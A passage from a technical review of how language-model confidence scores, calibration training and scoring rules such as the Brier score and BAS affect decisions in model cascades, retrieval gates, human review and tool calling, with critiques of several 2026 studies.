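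The table's AUROC and ECE are averages over the five decision models. The gains are in percentage points of balanced accuracy over the best single model. The first set uses escalation rates chosen in hindsight, and the second uses rates chosen on other items.

| Kind of hallucination | AUROC of confidence | ECE | Best share escalated | Gain, in hindsight | Gain, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
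| Contradicts known facts | 0.70 | 0.103 | 30% | 3.28 | 2.76 |
| Invents facts | 0.75 | 0.134 | 20% | 1.89 | 1.67 |
| Conflicts with the source | 0.74 | 0.093 | 20% | 1.94 | 1.58 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.70 | 0.136 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores instructions | 0.64 | 0.145 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.36 |

For texts that contradict themselves, every escalation rate above zero that the researchers tried lowered balanced accuracy. The gain on ignored instructions is small enough to be noise. Neither intrinsic measure predicts this pattern well. Confidence has the same AUROC for factual contradictions, where the cascade gained most, as for self-contradictions, where it gained nothing. Invented facts and self-contradictions have almost the same ECE. (These averages aren't the figures for the model that goes first in each cascade, and five kinds of error are few, so this is suggestive evidence.)

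Overlapping errors are a better explanation. The first model for self-contradictions was the Decider. Liu and colleagues compared its errors with those of each other decision model. On self-contradictions, 51% to 57% of the errors made by either model were made by both, the highest overlap of the five kinds. The Decider's overlap with GPT-6 Sol, the general-purpose language model in the study, was 50% for self-contradictions and 13% for conflicts with the source.

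Part of the successful cascades' gain might be available without a second model. On conflicts with the source, the Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated texts and wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the clean ones. Jev, the second model, missed 20.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, so adding a judge that flags more readily can raise it. Lowering the Decider's own cut-off would also flag more texts, but the researchers kept every model's cut-off at 0.5.

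### When a cascade pays by costing less

If two models share most of their errors, they also share most of their right answers, and the cheaper one can supply those. In Li and colleagues' cascade, for example, Jev costs about 1/277 as much per judgement as GPT-6 Astra. With a threshold of 0.9, Jev would keep 3,744 of 4,850 test cases. On those cases, Jev is right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. By the identity above, the cascade's advantage over GPT-6 is 0.77 × 0.3, or about 0.2 points. This accuracy gain is negligible, but the cascade calls GPT-6 on only 23% of the cases.

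In the same data, a fallback does correct the cases it receives. Jev's confidence was below 0.6 on 214 cases. Based on the published accuracies, the outcomes were as follows.

| | GPT-6 right | GPT-6 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jev right | 86 | 32 |
| Jev wrong | 63 | 33 |

GPT-6 corrected 63 of Jev's 96 errors but changed 32 of its 118 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 31 right answers. At a confidence of 1, by contrast, the two models were both right or both wrong on all but two of 2,332 cases, so paying for GPT-6 there would not have improved accuracy.

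Li and colleagues then fixed a threshold before testing it on 1,610 new comparisons between pairs of answers. The cascade escalated 31% of them and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. The saving shrinks when the cheap model is weak. In a live test on two new tasks, where Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but escalated 74% of the cases and saved only a quarter of the price.

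The quality of the ranking also seems to affect cost. Rao and Callison-Burch looked for the cheapest Jev-first cascade that matched the best language model on each dataset. On seven of the nine, it cost less than half as much as that model, usually with slightly lower accuracy on held-out cases. The two exceptions were the datasets where Jev's confidence ranked its errors worst. On one, with an AUROC of 0.57, the cascade cost 78% as much as the language model, and on ELLIPSE, with an AUROC of 0.49, it cost 99.8% as much. When a score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, the cascade has to escalate nearly everything. Jev's lower accuracy also contributed to the ELLIPSE result, since it was right on only 13% of those cases and the best language model on 30%.

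A cascade saves compute only if the alternative is to run the larger model on everything. In the sentiment experiment, the alternative was the first encoder alone, so each call to Gemma added compute and was justified only if it improved predictions. On NewsMTSC, the policy that performed best on the development data took about 13 minutes of GPU time per 1,000 articles, on top of the first encoder's own runs, and raised Macro-F1 by 1.7 points. Averaging the two encoders on the least confident 10% took about two seconds and raised it by 1.5 points.

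Even a cascade meant only to save money can lose accuracy if its threshold is wrong. Li and colleagues found that choosing the threshold by the best estimate from about 100 labelled cases gave the cascade about a 45% risk of scoring more than two points below GPT-6. Using the lower end of a confidence interval instead cut that risk to about 5%.

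## Training and recalibration studies that report better decisions

Five studies from 2026 report that improving a score, or adding one where there was none, led to better or more efficient decisions. Other factors could also have produced these gains. Training a model to report its confidence accurately can change how many questions it gets right. A gain credited to the score can come from a well-placed threshold, and a rival gate can look bad because nobody tuned it. For each study, it therefore matters whether the ranking improved or only the values, whether the model's own accuracy changed, how the researchers set the threshold, and whether the poorer score got the same help and tuning.

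### A fine-tuned model that ranks its errors better

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, improved the confidence score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by fine-tuning the model on 5,000 examples from each of several tasks. For open questions they used a variant of P(True), in which a prompt asks the model whether its answer is correct and the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For trivia and mathematics, the examples included the model's own right and wrong answers, so the training covered the same judgement that the score is based on.

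Averaged over seven tasks, AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, so both the ranking and the calibration of the scores improved. Average accuracy also rose, from 78.2% to 82.0%, but accuracy on TriviaQA without documents fell from 54.2% to 52.5%.

The study's gate, built on TriviaQA, searches when the first answer's score is below a threshold, answers again with up to five documents, and returns whichever answer has the higher score. With this gate, the fine-tuned model gets 95% of the gain from always searching while searching on 58% of the questions. An oracle gate could gain more than always searching does.

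The paper compares gates built on the better and the worse score. It reports each model's gain over its own unaided accuracy, which doesn't show that the fine-tuned model starts lower. Adding each gain to that model's unaided accuracy gives its final accuracy.

| Model behind the gate | Threshold | Questions searched (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 21.5 | 62.1 |
| Original | 0.90 | 30.6 | 64.8 |
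| Original | Always search | 100 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.20 | 19.4 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.70 | 57.6 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuned | Always search | 100 | 72.3 |

When both gates search on about a fifth of the questions, the fine-tuned gate gains more correct answers per search than the original (0.43 against 0.37) but is slightly less accurate overall. Its advantage appears when it searches on 58% of questions, a rate for which the original model has no entry. Xie and colleagues attribute the missing entry to the original gate's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1, so that it searched on 25% to 30% of questions at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9.

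But they never tried a threshold above 0.9. The original model's scores for the top 60% of questions all round to 1.000, but the later decimals still rank these questions usefully: accuracy rises from 45% in the lowest tenth of the questions in that group to 94% in the highest. A threshold set by share of questions, or a fixed one such as 0.9999, would have let the original gate search on 40% or 60% of them.

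The published bins allow a fairer comparison, in which each gate searches on the lowest-scoring questions first. The table shows the percentage of those questions that the model had already answered correctly, where a search can't help and may do harm.

| Questions searched (%) | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 23.9 | 13.0 |
| 60 | 33.4 | 26.6 |

At every budget, the fine-tuned model wastes fewer searches on right answers, and the difference is far larger than its lower accuracy can explain. This is good evidence that better ranking helps a gate choose when to search. How much it improves final accuracy for the same number of searches is still unknown, because the binned data don't show which answers the documents would have corrected. At a threshold of 0.2, more than 90% of the fine-tuned model's answers selected for search were wrong, but each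 search added only 0.43 right answers on average.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Xie and colleagues attribute the bunched scores to reinforcement learning, which developers usually apply as the last stage of training. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the training data, so an answer that is right 70% of the time should end up with a probability near 0.7. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of any answer with an above-average reward, so even a slight advantage can push the probability close to 1 over many updates.

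They tested this by training the same model on the same data in three ways. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favours those with above-average reward. DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

| | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
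| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but compared with the starting model, only DPO's AUROC got worse. Both methods lowered the ECE, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy closing part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. On TriviaQA, both also raised the AUROC, from 0.829 to 0.869 and 0.851. The starting model's developer had already trained it with GRPO, so the experiment has no measurement from before reinforcement learning. It does show that fine-tuning after reinforcement learning can repair confidence, and that more reinforcement learning doesn't.

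In a second, more direct experiment, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. On mathematics tests, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.344 to 0.315 and the AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.732. On general questions, which the training didn't cover, the ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515 and the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.642. This harm was small, and most of the overconfidence existed before training.

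An obvious remedy is to reward honest confidence as well. One method, RLCR, uses

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated at 0.9 earns −0.81, and at 0.2 it earns −0.04. During this training the ECE fell but the AUROC didn't rise.

The proposed reason is that the model almost never tries low values. Fewer than 5% of its responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even counting the wrong answers. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so and $J$ the average reward, the push that training gives to that value's logit (the number that sets its probability) is

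$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training gives a confidence score that appears once in 200 answers a push of at most 0.005, however well that score would fit. The model can satisfy the calibration reward on average by shifting between a few high scores, and it never learns to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The paper's method, CalibSFT, therefore adds a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers per question and gives each a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, the training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the answers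 but reasoning only from the right ones.

On general questions, this stage alone cut the ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. This stage followed by reinforcement learning improved both measures for all five methods tested.

### A threshold with an accuracy guarantee

The same researchers tested the better scores by using them to route 4,828 mathematics questions. Qwen3-8B answers first and states its confidence. If that confidence is below a threshold, the question goes to Qwen3.7-Flash, a stronger model that gets 82.58% right when it answers every question. The operator sets a tolerance, such as 2%, for how far accuracy may fall below that level.

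The guarantee bounds the probability $L$ that the gate keeps the small model's answer, that answer is wrong, and the stronger model would have been right. Every other kept answer leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it, so the accuracy lost by not escalating everything can't exceed $L$.

The researchers use half of the questions (2,414) to choose the threshold. For each of 102 candidate thresholds, they count how often the harmful event occurred and use the binomial distribution to compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on $L$. Each bound has a 0.05/102 chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the 102 is too low is at most 5%. They then choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the tolerance, since that escalates the fewest questions.

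This certainty requires the gate to be more cautious. At a tolerance of 2%, the binomial distribution allows about 26 harmful cases among the 2,414 questions, or 1.1%. At 1%, it allows about nine, or 0.4%. Halving the tolerance therefore cuts the allowed number of harmful cases to about a third, and the gate has to escalate many more questions.

The table compares four reinforcement learning methods, first without CalibSFT and then with it. AUROC and the small model's accuracy are averages over the eight mathematics datasets.

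| Method | AUROC | Small model's accuracy (%) | Escalated at 1% tolerance (%) | Escalated at 2% tolerance (%) | Final accuracy at 2% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.824 → 0.863 | 65.3 → 67.2 | 65.0 → 60.3 | 45.9 → 39.2 | 83.3 → 82.5 |
| ReDoubt | 0.811 → 0.870 | 65.6 → 67.6 | 67.4 → 55.3 | 43.1 → 36.3 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
| CoCA | 0.807 → 0.856 | 63.6 → 65.1 | 98.7 → 71.7 | 98.7 → 51.2 | 82.6 → 82.4 |
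| DCPO | 0.782 → 0.851 | 64.7 → 64.8 | 82.9 → 77.4 | 82.9 → 33.3 | 82.6 → 82.8 |

On average, CalibSFT reduced escalation by 12.3 points at a tolerance of 1% and by 27.7 points at 2%. This is the fairest comparison of the five studies. The ranking improved, both versions could escalate to the same stronger model, and the same procedure set their thresholds on separate questions. The small model's accuracy rose by up to two points, which explains some of the gain, but DCPO's accuracy hardly changed, and its escalations at 2% fell by an amount equal to half of all questions.

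The averages combine two very different cases. For RLCR and ReDoubt, the saving at 2% is about seven points, but final accuracy is 0.6 to 0.9 points lower, so some of the saving comes from accepting lower accuracy. The large savings come from CoCA and DCPO, where the old gates escalated exactly the same share at both tolerances, as would be expected if most answers had the same few stated values. Lowering the threshold past such a value admits a large block of answers at once, which violates the bound.

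CalibSFT spreads the values out, so the gate can stop partway. A gate can also get a finer score in other ways, such as from the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence. The researchers measured the AUROC and ECE of that score for RLCR but didn't route with it. If it had broken the ties for CoCA and DCPO, CalibSFT would probably have helped them less.

The benefit of a better ranking also depends on how strict the requirement is. In a second test, the model answers only if its confidence is high enough, and the same kind of bound keeps the error rate among its answers below a limit. With a 10% limit on mathematics, CalibSFT raised the share of questions that the RLCR model could answer from 31.4% to 62.6%. With a 20% limit, the share rose from 86.4% to 88.6%, and a perfect ranking would have reached only 92.3%. On general questions with a 20% limit, models trained with any of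 the five methods could answer no questions without CalibSFT. With it, they answered 17% to 23%, compared with 54.5% for a perfect ranking.

Both tests set the threshold by counting errors, so they don't need calibrated scores. Only the ranking of the answers matters, provided the candidate thresholds are spaced closely enough.

### Savings when the order stays the same

In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) attributes better decisions directly to calibration. The cascade uses a 4B-parameter model, with a 12B-parameter model as backup, to extract camera settings and other entities from 75,000 search queries in a commercial photo-management system. The raw score is the gap between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the output. Isotonic regression converts this score to a probability of error and lowers the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, both measured on the data used to fit the regression.

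At an F1 of 0.91, the cascade costs 2.08 relative to a cost of 1 for the small model and 3.02 for the large one. That is 31% less than sending everything to the large model (95% interval 27% to 35%). Kotte concludes that engineering effort should go into calibration, not threshold tuning.

The 31% saving over the large model alone doesn't show that recalibration helps, because a gate on the raw score would also save money. Isotonic regression keeps the queries in the same order apart from ties, so a threshold on the raw gap could escalate the same ones. A more relevant comparison is with the conformal gate, which uses the same raw gap but sets the threshold by a different statistical method, and which cost 2.18. Since the order is the same, the 5% difference between the conformal gate and UCCI must come from where the threshold landed, from ties or from chance, and 2.18 is inside the interval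 around UCCI's cost. The paper doesn't compare the raw gap with the recalibrated one when both thresholds are tuned for an F1 of 0.91, which would settle the question. Its comparison of calibration methods reports only the ECE.

A gate that used entropy cost 2.31. Entropy is a different score and may rank the queries worse, so this comparison is a more plausible example of better ranking leading to better decisions, though it has nothing to do with calibration.

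The published costs are too low because the formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has to run first to produce the score. These figures are still enough to calculate the share of queries that each gate escalated, and then the full cost.

| Gate | Published cost | Escalated (%) | Cost including every small-model run |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 | 53 | 2.61 |
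| Conformal, same raw score | 2.18 | 58 | 2.76 |
| Tuned confidence threshold | 2.24 | 61 | 2.85 |
| Entropy | 2.31 | 65 | 2.96 |
| Large model only | 3.02 | 100 | 3.02 |

When the full cost is counted, UCCI's saving drops from 31% to 13%, and it does slightly worse than choosing at random which queries go to the large model. The two models have F1 scores of 0.847 and 0.932, so sending a random 74% of queries to the large model would reach about 0.91 at a cost of roughly 2.50. A cascade needs a bigger price difference between the models to offset the cost of its first step. If the large model cost ten times as much as the small one, the full cost would be about 6.3 for UCCI, 7.7 for the random router and 10 for the large model alone.

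The study makes a useful check that few others make, which is whether the large model does equally well whichever queries it receives. The proof that a threshold is optimal assumes this. The large model's F1 was 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 overall, which is close to the condition in the worked example under which a low score is reason enough to escalate. A better-ranked score should therefore lead to better decisions on this workload.

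### Sending doubtful content to human reviewers

Human help comes closest to that ideal, at least in theory. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models label texts and videos for hateful, violent or otherwise harmful content. A gate then selected labels for a person to check. The researchers calculated costs as if the reviewer were always right, so the benefit of help equals the probability that the model is wrong.

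Each baseline gate uses a single score, such as the entropy or the probability of the chosen label. The new gate uses a small linear model to combine these scores with the stated confidence and two flags that the language model can set, one for insufficient evidence and one for cases the policy doesn't cover. Both kinds of gate use the same language model, so its accuracy can't explain any difference between them. For the new gate, the researchers tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out training data and used the one with the lowest cost in the test.

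The table gives the best single score first, then the combined one. Costs are in dollars for the whole test set. Trusting every label would cost \$127 for the texts and \$42 for the videos.

| Model and test set | AUROC | Cost (\$) | Labels escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, texts | 0.836 → 0.935 | 132 → 38 | 331 → 148 |
| GPT-4o, texts | 0.905 → 0.906 | 74 → 51 | 275 → 151 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, videos | 0.752 → 0.683 | 51 → 40 | 90 → 20 |
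| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, videos | 0.674 → 0.694 | 80 → 45 | 162 → 64 |

For GPT-4o mini, the ranking improved a lot and the cost fell a lot. The cost also fell by nearly a third for GPT-4o, whose ranking stayed the same, and by a fifth for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose ranking got worse. For those two models, the gain must come from escalating fewer labels, which a stricter escalation threshold on the old score could also have done. Several single-score gates had a higher cost than trusting every label. A properly tuned gate should seldom do worse than that, because it can escalate almost nothing, so the baselines evidently had poor thresholds.

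There is also a problem with the cost formula. Let $m$ be the number of errors that the gate misses, $k$ the number it catches and $u$ the number of right labels it sends for review. If a missed error costs 1 and a review costs $r$, the total cost of running the gate is

$$m + r\,(k + u).$$

Bachar and colleagues instead use $m + (r - 1)\,k + r\,u$. When a reviewer catches an error, the error drops out of $m$, and the formula then subtracts its cost again.

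The effect is large because they set $r$ at about 0.64. In the GPT-4o mini test, the published F1 scores imply that the gate caught 105 of the 150 errors, missed 45 and sent 43 correct labels for review. The plain formula gives a cost of 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140, compared with 150 for trusting every label. That is a saving of 7%, whereas the published costs imply 70%. For GPT-4o, the gate's cost by the same formula is about 153, slightly more than with no review.

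The combined score still easily beats the best single score, which comes to about 245 for GPT-4o mini. The evidence that a better score makes escalation to people cheaper therefore still holds, but at these prices the reviews are barely worth paying for. This may be because too many labels are escalated. Under Chow's rule, when a review costs 64% as much as an error, a calibrated gate should escalate a label only if it has less than a 36% chance of being right. The researchers found that the best threshold under their formula was usually near 0.5, which sends people many labels that aren't worth checking.

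### Agents that see their own scores

*CalVerT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) puts the scores into the agent's prompt and lets the agent choose the action, whereas the four studies described so far use a fixed rule. Before each step, the agent sees two self-knowledge scores, one from a yes-or-no question about its answer and one from agreement among samples. It also sees two grounding scores, in which a separate 7B-parameter model estimates how well the retrieved passages support the answer's claims. The agent can then commit to the answer, retrieve, rewrite the answer or split the question into smaller ones.

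With the scores, Qwen3-32B's F1 on 2Wiki rose from 66.0 to 69.7, and it took 1.9 fewer steps per question. On WiTQA, a set of simple factual questions, it retrieved more often and improved from 82.2 to 86.9. But Mistral's 24B model lost 2.7 points on HotpotQA while taking 2.6 fewer steps, and the scores made the agent worse when it used the smaller Qwen3-8B.

These experiments compare an agent that has scores with one that doesn't. The researchers checked that the confidence was reasonably calibrated, with an ECE below 0.10 on 300 trivia questions, but they didn't test the agent with a badly calibrated version of the same score. The results are evidence for giving agents information about their answers, but they don't isolate the effect of calibration.

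Vinod and colleagues replaced the uncertainty gate in each of five existing retrieval systems with the calibrated confidence score and tested the systems on 100 HotpotQA questions.

| System | F1 with its own gate | F1 with calibrated confidence | Change in total actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARG | 45.1 | 60.5 | +36 |
| SeaKR | 51.0 | 58.7 | +31 |
| Verify-and-Edit | 38.8 | 41.0 | +22 |
| Self-Ask | 60.3 | 61.7 | −5 |
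| SUGAR | 61.3 | 60.3 | −34 |

F1 rose in four of the five systems. But ranking the systems by F1 gain gives the same order as ranking them by the number of actions the new gate added (last column). Retrieval usually helps on HotpotQA, and in the 35-method comparison always searching beat never searching by more than 12 points. The researchers had set TARG's threshold to search on about 40% of the questions, so 36 more actions per hundred questions could nearly double its search rate. A fair test would have let the old gates search as often as the new one.

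Training helped the smaller model use the scores. After reinforcement learning with the scores in its prompt, Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 45.6 on 200 held-out HotpotQA questions, compared with 39.7 after the same training without them. The two versions differed by 14 exact matches. The reward included a small penalty for each retrieval and each extra step, which gave the agent a reason to learn when help was worthwhile.

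The ablation on 2Wiki is evidence against relying on self-knowledge alone. Qwen3-32B did worst when Vinod and colleagues gave it only the calibrated confidence, without the grounding scores. The agent kept splitting questions and rewriting answers until it ran out of steps. Grounding scores alone recovered much of the loss, and both together did best. The confidence was based on the model's own knowledge before any search and stayed the same while the agent worked on a subquestion, so it didn't measure whether the passages the agent had just found were enough.

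## Measures that score confidence by the decisions it supports

AUROC and calibration error ignore how much harm a mistake does, so they judge a confidence score the same way whether the system deletes files or recommends films. Two recent measures therefore assign a penalty to wrong answers and calculate the net benefit to a user who follows the score. A third, from psychology, tries to separate how well a model detects its own errors from how accurate it is and how confident it tends to be. All three build on older theory.

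### The three parts of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers that have the same score, and let $s_k$ be the score of group $k$, $a_k$ its accuracy, $n_k$ its size and $a$ the accuracy over all $n$ answers. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(s_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

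Reliability is a squared form of calibration error. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between the groups, which a gate needs to distinguish between questions. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy.

The ten invented answers used earlier are sorted into two bins, with mean scores of 0.85 and 0.40 and accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2. If each answer is given its bin's mean score, the reliability is 0.021, the resolution is 0.090 and the uncertainty is 0.250, so the Brier score is 0.181. The original scores get 0.174 because they also carry some information within the bins. Recalibration can remove the reliability term of 0.021, but it can't add resolution.

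*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two hypothetical models to show why the parts of the Brier score matter. Model A always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. A's calibration error is zero and B's is 0.16, but only B's confidence shows which answers to trust. A's Brier score of 0.09 consists entirely of uncertainty. B's is 0.074, because its resolution of 0.16 cancels its uncertainty and leaves only miscalibration, which a simple remapping of its stated confidence would remove.

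### A price for each wrong answer

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, study models that call tools, which means writing commands for other software to execute. A wrong command may return a statistic about the wrong tennis player, or it may erase a user's files. Their gate executes a command only if the confidence $\hat p$ is high enough. The four possible outcomes have payoffs $tp$ (a right command executed), $fp$ (a wrong one executed), $tn$ (a wrong one skipped) and $fn$ (a right one skipped). Executing has the higher expected payoff when

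$$\hat p > \tau = \frac{tn - fp}{(tp - fn) + (tn - fp)}.$$

In the experiments, the payoff is 1 for a correct command, 0 for a skipped one and $fp$, a negative number, for a wrong one. The threshold is $-fp/(1-fp)$, so $fp$ values of $-1/9$, $-1$ and $-9$ give thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Expected tool-calling utility is the average payoff per command.

Medical statisticians had used the same quantity for years. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge models that predict disease. At a threshold $t$, the net benefit of treating everyone whose predicted risk is above $t$ is

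$$\text{net benefit}(t) = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so net benefit subtracts 1/9 of a cancer found for each unnecessary biopsy. If the decision is whether to execute a tool call instead of whether to treat a patient, net benefit at $t=\tau$ is the expected tool-calling utility. Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one for comparison. Subramani and colleagues draw the same kind of plot, with lines for always executing and never executing.

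The table applies this payoff to the ten answers with their original scores and with a bolder version that raises only the top three, from 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997. The order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.84, and the calibration error rises only from 0.125 to 0.154. A system that never answers earns 0.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Always answer | Original scores | Bolder scores |
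|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4.00 | 0.10 | −0.70 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is small, answering every question is nearly the best policy, and the confidence score hardly matters. When the penalty is large, the scores that assign higher confidence let through the third answer on the list, which is wrong, and its penalty exceeds the total credit from the right answers.

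Subramani and colleagues found this pattern in real tool calls. Their estimator, MICE, compares the model's final command with the text each intermediate layer would have produced. It assumes that a command that took shape gradually is more reliable than one that changed in the last few layers. They tested seven confidence scores on 750 requests covering 50 tools, and the table shows three of them for Llama 3.1 8B. The raw score is the product of the token probabilities, and the recalibrated score maps it to the observed accuracy of training calls with similar raw scores.

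| Score | Calibration error | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Average over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.229 | 0.240 | −0.129 | −0.579 | −0.127 |
| Recalibrated | 0.032 | 0.239 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| MICE (random forest) | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.104 |

At the lowest threshold, the raw score ranks second of the seven, though its lead over the recalibrated score is worth less than one correct command in 750. At the other two thresholds, it ranks last. An evaluation at a single threshold could therefore rank it either second or last.

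The recalibrated score and MICE have the same calibration error but support different decisions. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the recalibrated score yields exactly the same payoff as never executing a command, presumably because it almost never rises that high. MICE still identifies some commands worth executing, but its gain is modest. The payoffs at 0.1 suggest that about 32% of the commands were correct, so an oracle gate would have a payoff of about 0.32 at every threshold.

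### Averaging over every threshold

A researcher comparing models for general use doesn't know what a wrong answer will cost the people who use them. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore average over all possible costs. Their Behavioral Alignment Score assumes a user who accepts the answer if the confidence $s$ is at least $t$, earning 1 if it is right and losing $t/(1-t)$ if it is wrong. Abstaining earns 0. They average the payoff over all $t$ from 0 to 1 with equal weight. A right answer earns 1 at every threshold up to $s$, which adds up to $s$. A wrong one loses money over the same range:

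$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s).$$

BAS is the mean of these amounts over all answers. Subramani and colleagues calculated the same quantity from 999 thresholds a year earlier, and it appears in the last column of the table above.

In the invented set, the contributions of the five right answers add up to 3.90 and those of the five wrong ones to −1.55, of which −1.05 comes from the wrong answer at 0.85. BAS, the average over all ten answers, is therefore 0.23. For the bolder scores it is −0.13, so averaged over all penalties for a wrong answer, a user would do better never to accept an answer.

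Wu and colleagues prove that the expected score is highest when the stated confidence $s$ equals the true probability $p$ of a right answer. The expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, and its derivative, $1 - (1-p)/(1-s)$, is zero only at $s = p$. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score and log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) are also proper.

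Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that these rules have a common structure. Each is an average over decision thresholds of the cost of wrong decisions, and they differ only in the weight they give to each threshold. Suppose that at threshold $c$, accepting a wrong answer costs $c$ and withholding a right one costs $1-c$. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell(s,y) = \int_0^1 w(c)\,\bigl[c\,\mathbf{1}[s\ge c,\,y=0] + (1-c)\,\mathbf{1}[s<c,\,y=1]\bigr]\,dc.$$

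| Measure | Weight $w(c)$ |
|---|---|
| Brier score | $2$ |
| Log loss | $1/\bigl(c(1-c)\bigr)$ |
| BAS | $1/(1-c)$, with the loss subtracted from accuracy |

The Brier score weights all confidence thresholds equally, log loss puts heavy weight on both ends, and BAS puts it only on the top end, where wrong answers are penalized most. For one right and one wrong answer, log loss is the same whether both are stated at 0.999 confidence or both at 0.001, but Wu and colleagues calculate a BAS of −2.45 in the first case and about 0 in the second. In their experiments, BAS still tracked log loss closely because the models were rarely underconfident.

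The table of weights also shows that BAS can never exceed the model's accuracy. If two models have equally good self-knowledge, the more accurate one will usually have the higher BAS. Wu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to have higher BAS, which is partly a consequence of the formula.

Their main empirical argument for BAS is that models with nearly equal scores on the usual tests can differ widely on it. They asked 12 models for an answer and a confidence on three question sets, including SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were hard for all 12. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average error rate among accepted answers as the system accepts more of them, from most to least confident, so lower is better.

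| SimpleQA | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2 | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

The researchers explain the gap by Llama's larger number of wrong answers stated with near certainty. They call such errors rare, but judging by the formula, they probably aren't. Confidence is capped at 0.9999, so a wrong answer at the cap loses 8.2, while one stated at 0.95 loses 2.0. The whole gap would appear if about 28% of all answers were wrong and their confidence rose from 0.95 to the cap. That rise would change the calibration error by only 0.014.

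A shift from 0.95 to certainty changes decisions only for users whose threshold is above 0.95, for whom a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. For someone with a threshold of 0.7, the two models could be equally useful. The size of the gap depends on the cap on confidence. With a cap of 0.999999, an error made with certainty would lose 12.8. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate agents, also warns that a single near-certain error can dominate the score.

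Wu and colleagues also give a weighted version of the measure for operators who know roughly how harmful errors are to them. For the three models they tested, putting more weight on high thresholds lowered every score but did not change the models' ranking on any of the three question sets. An operator with a narrow range of plausible harm would learn more from the decision curve over that range.

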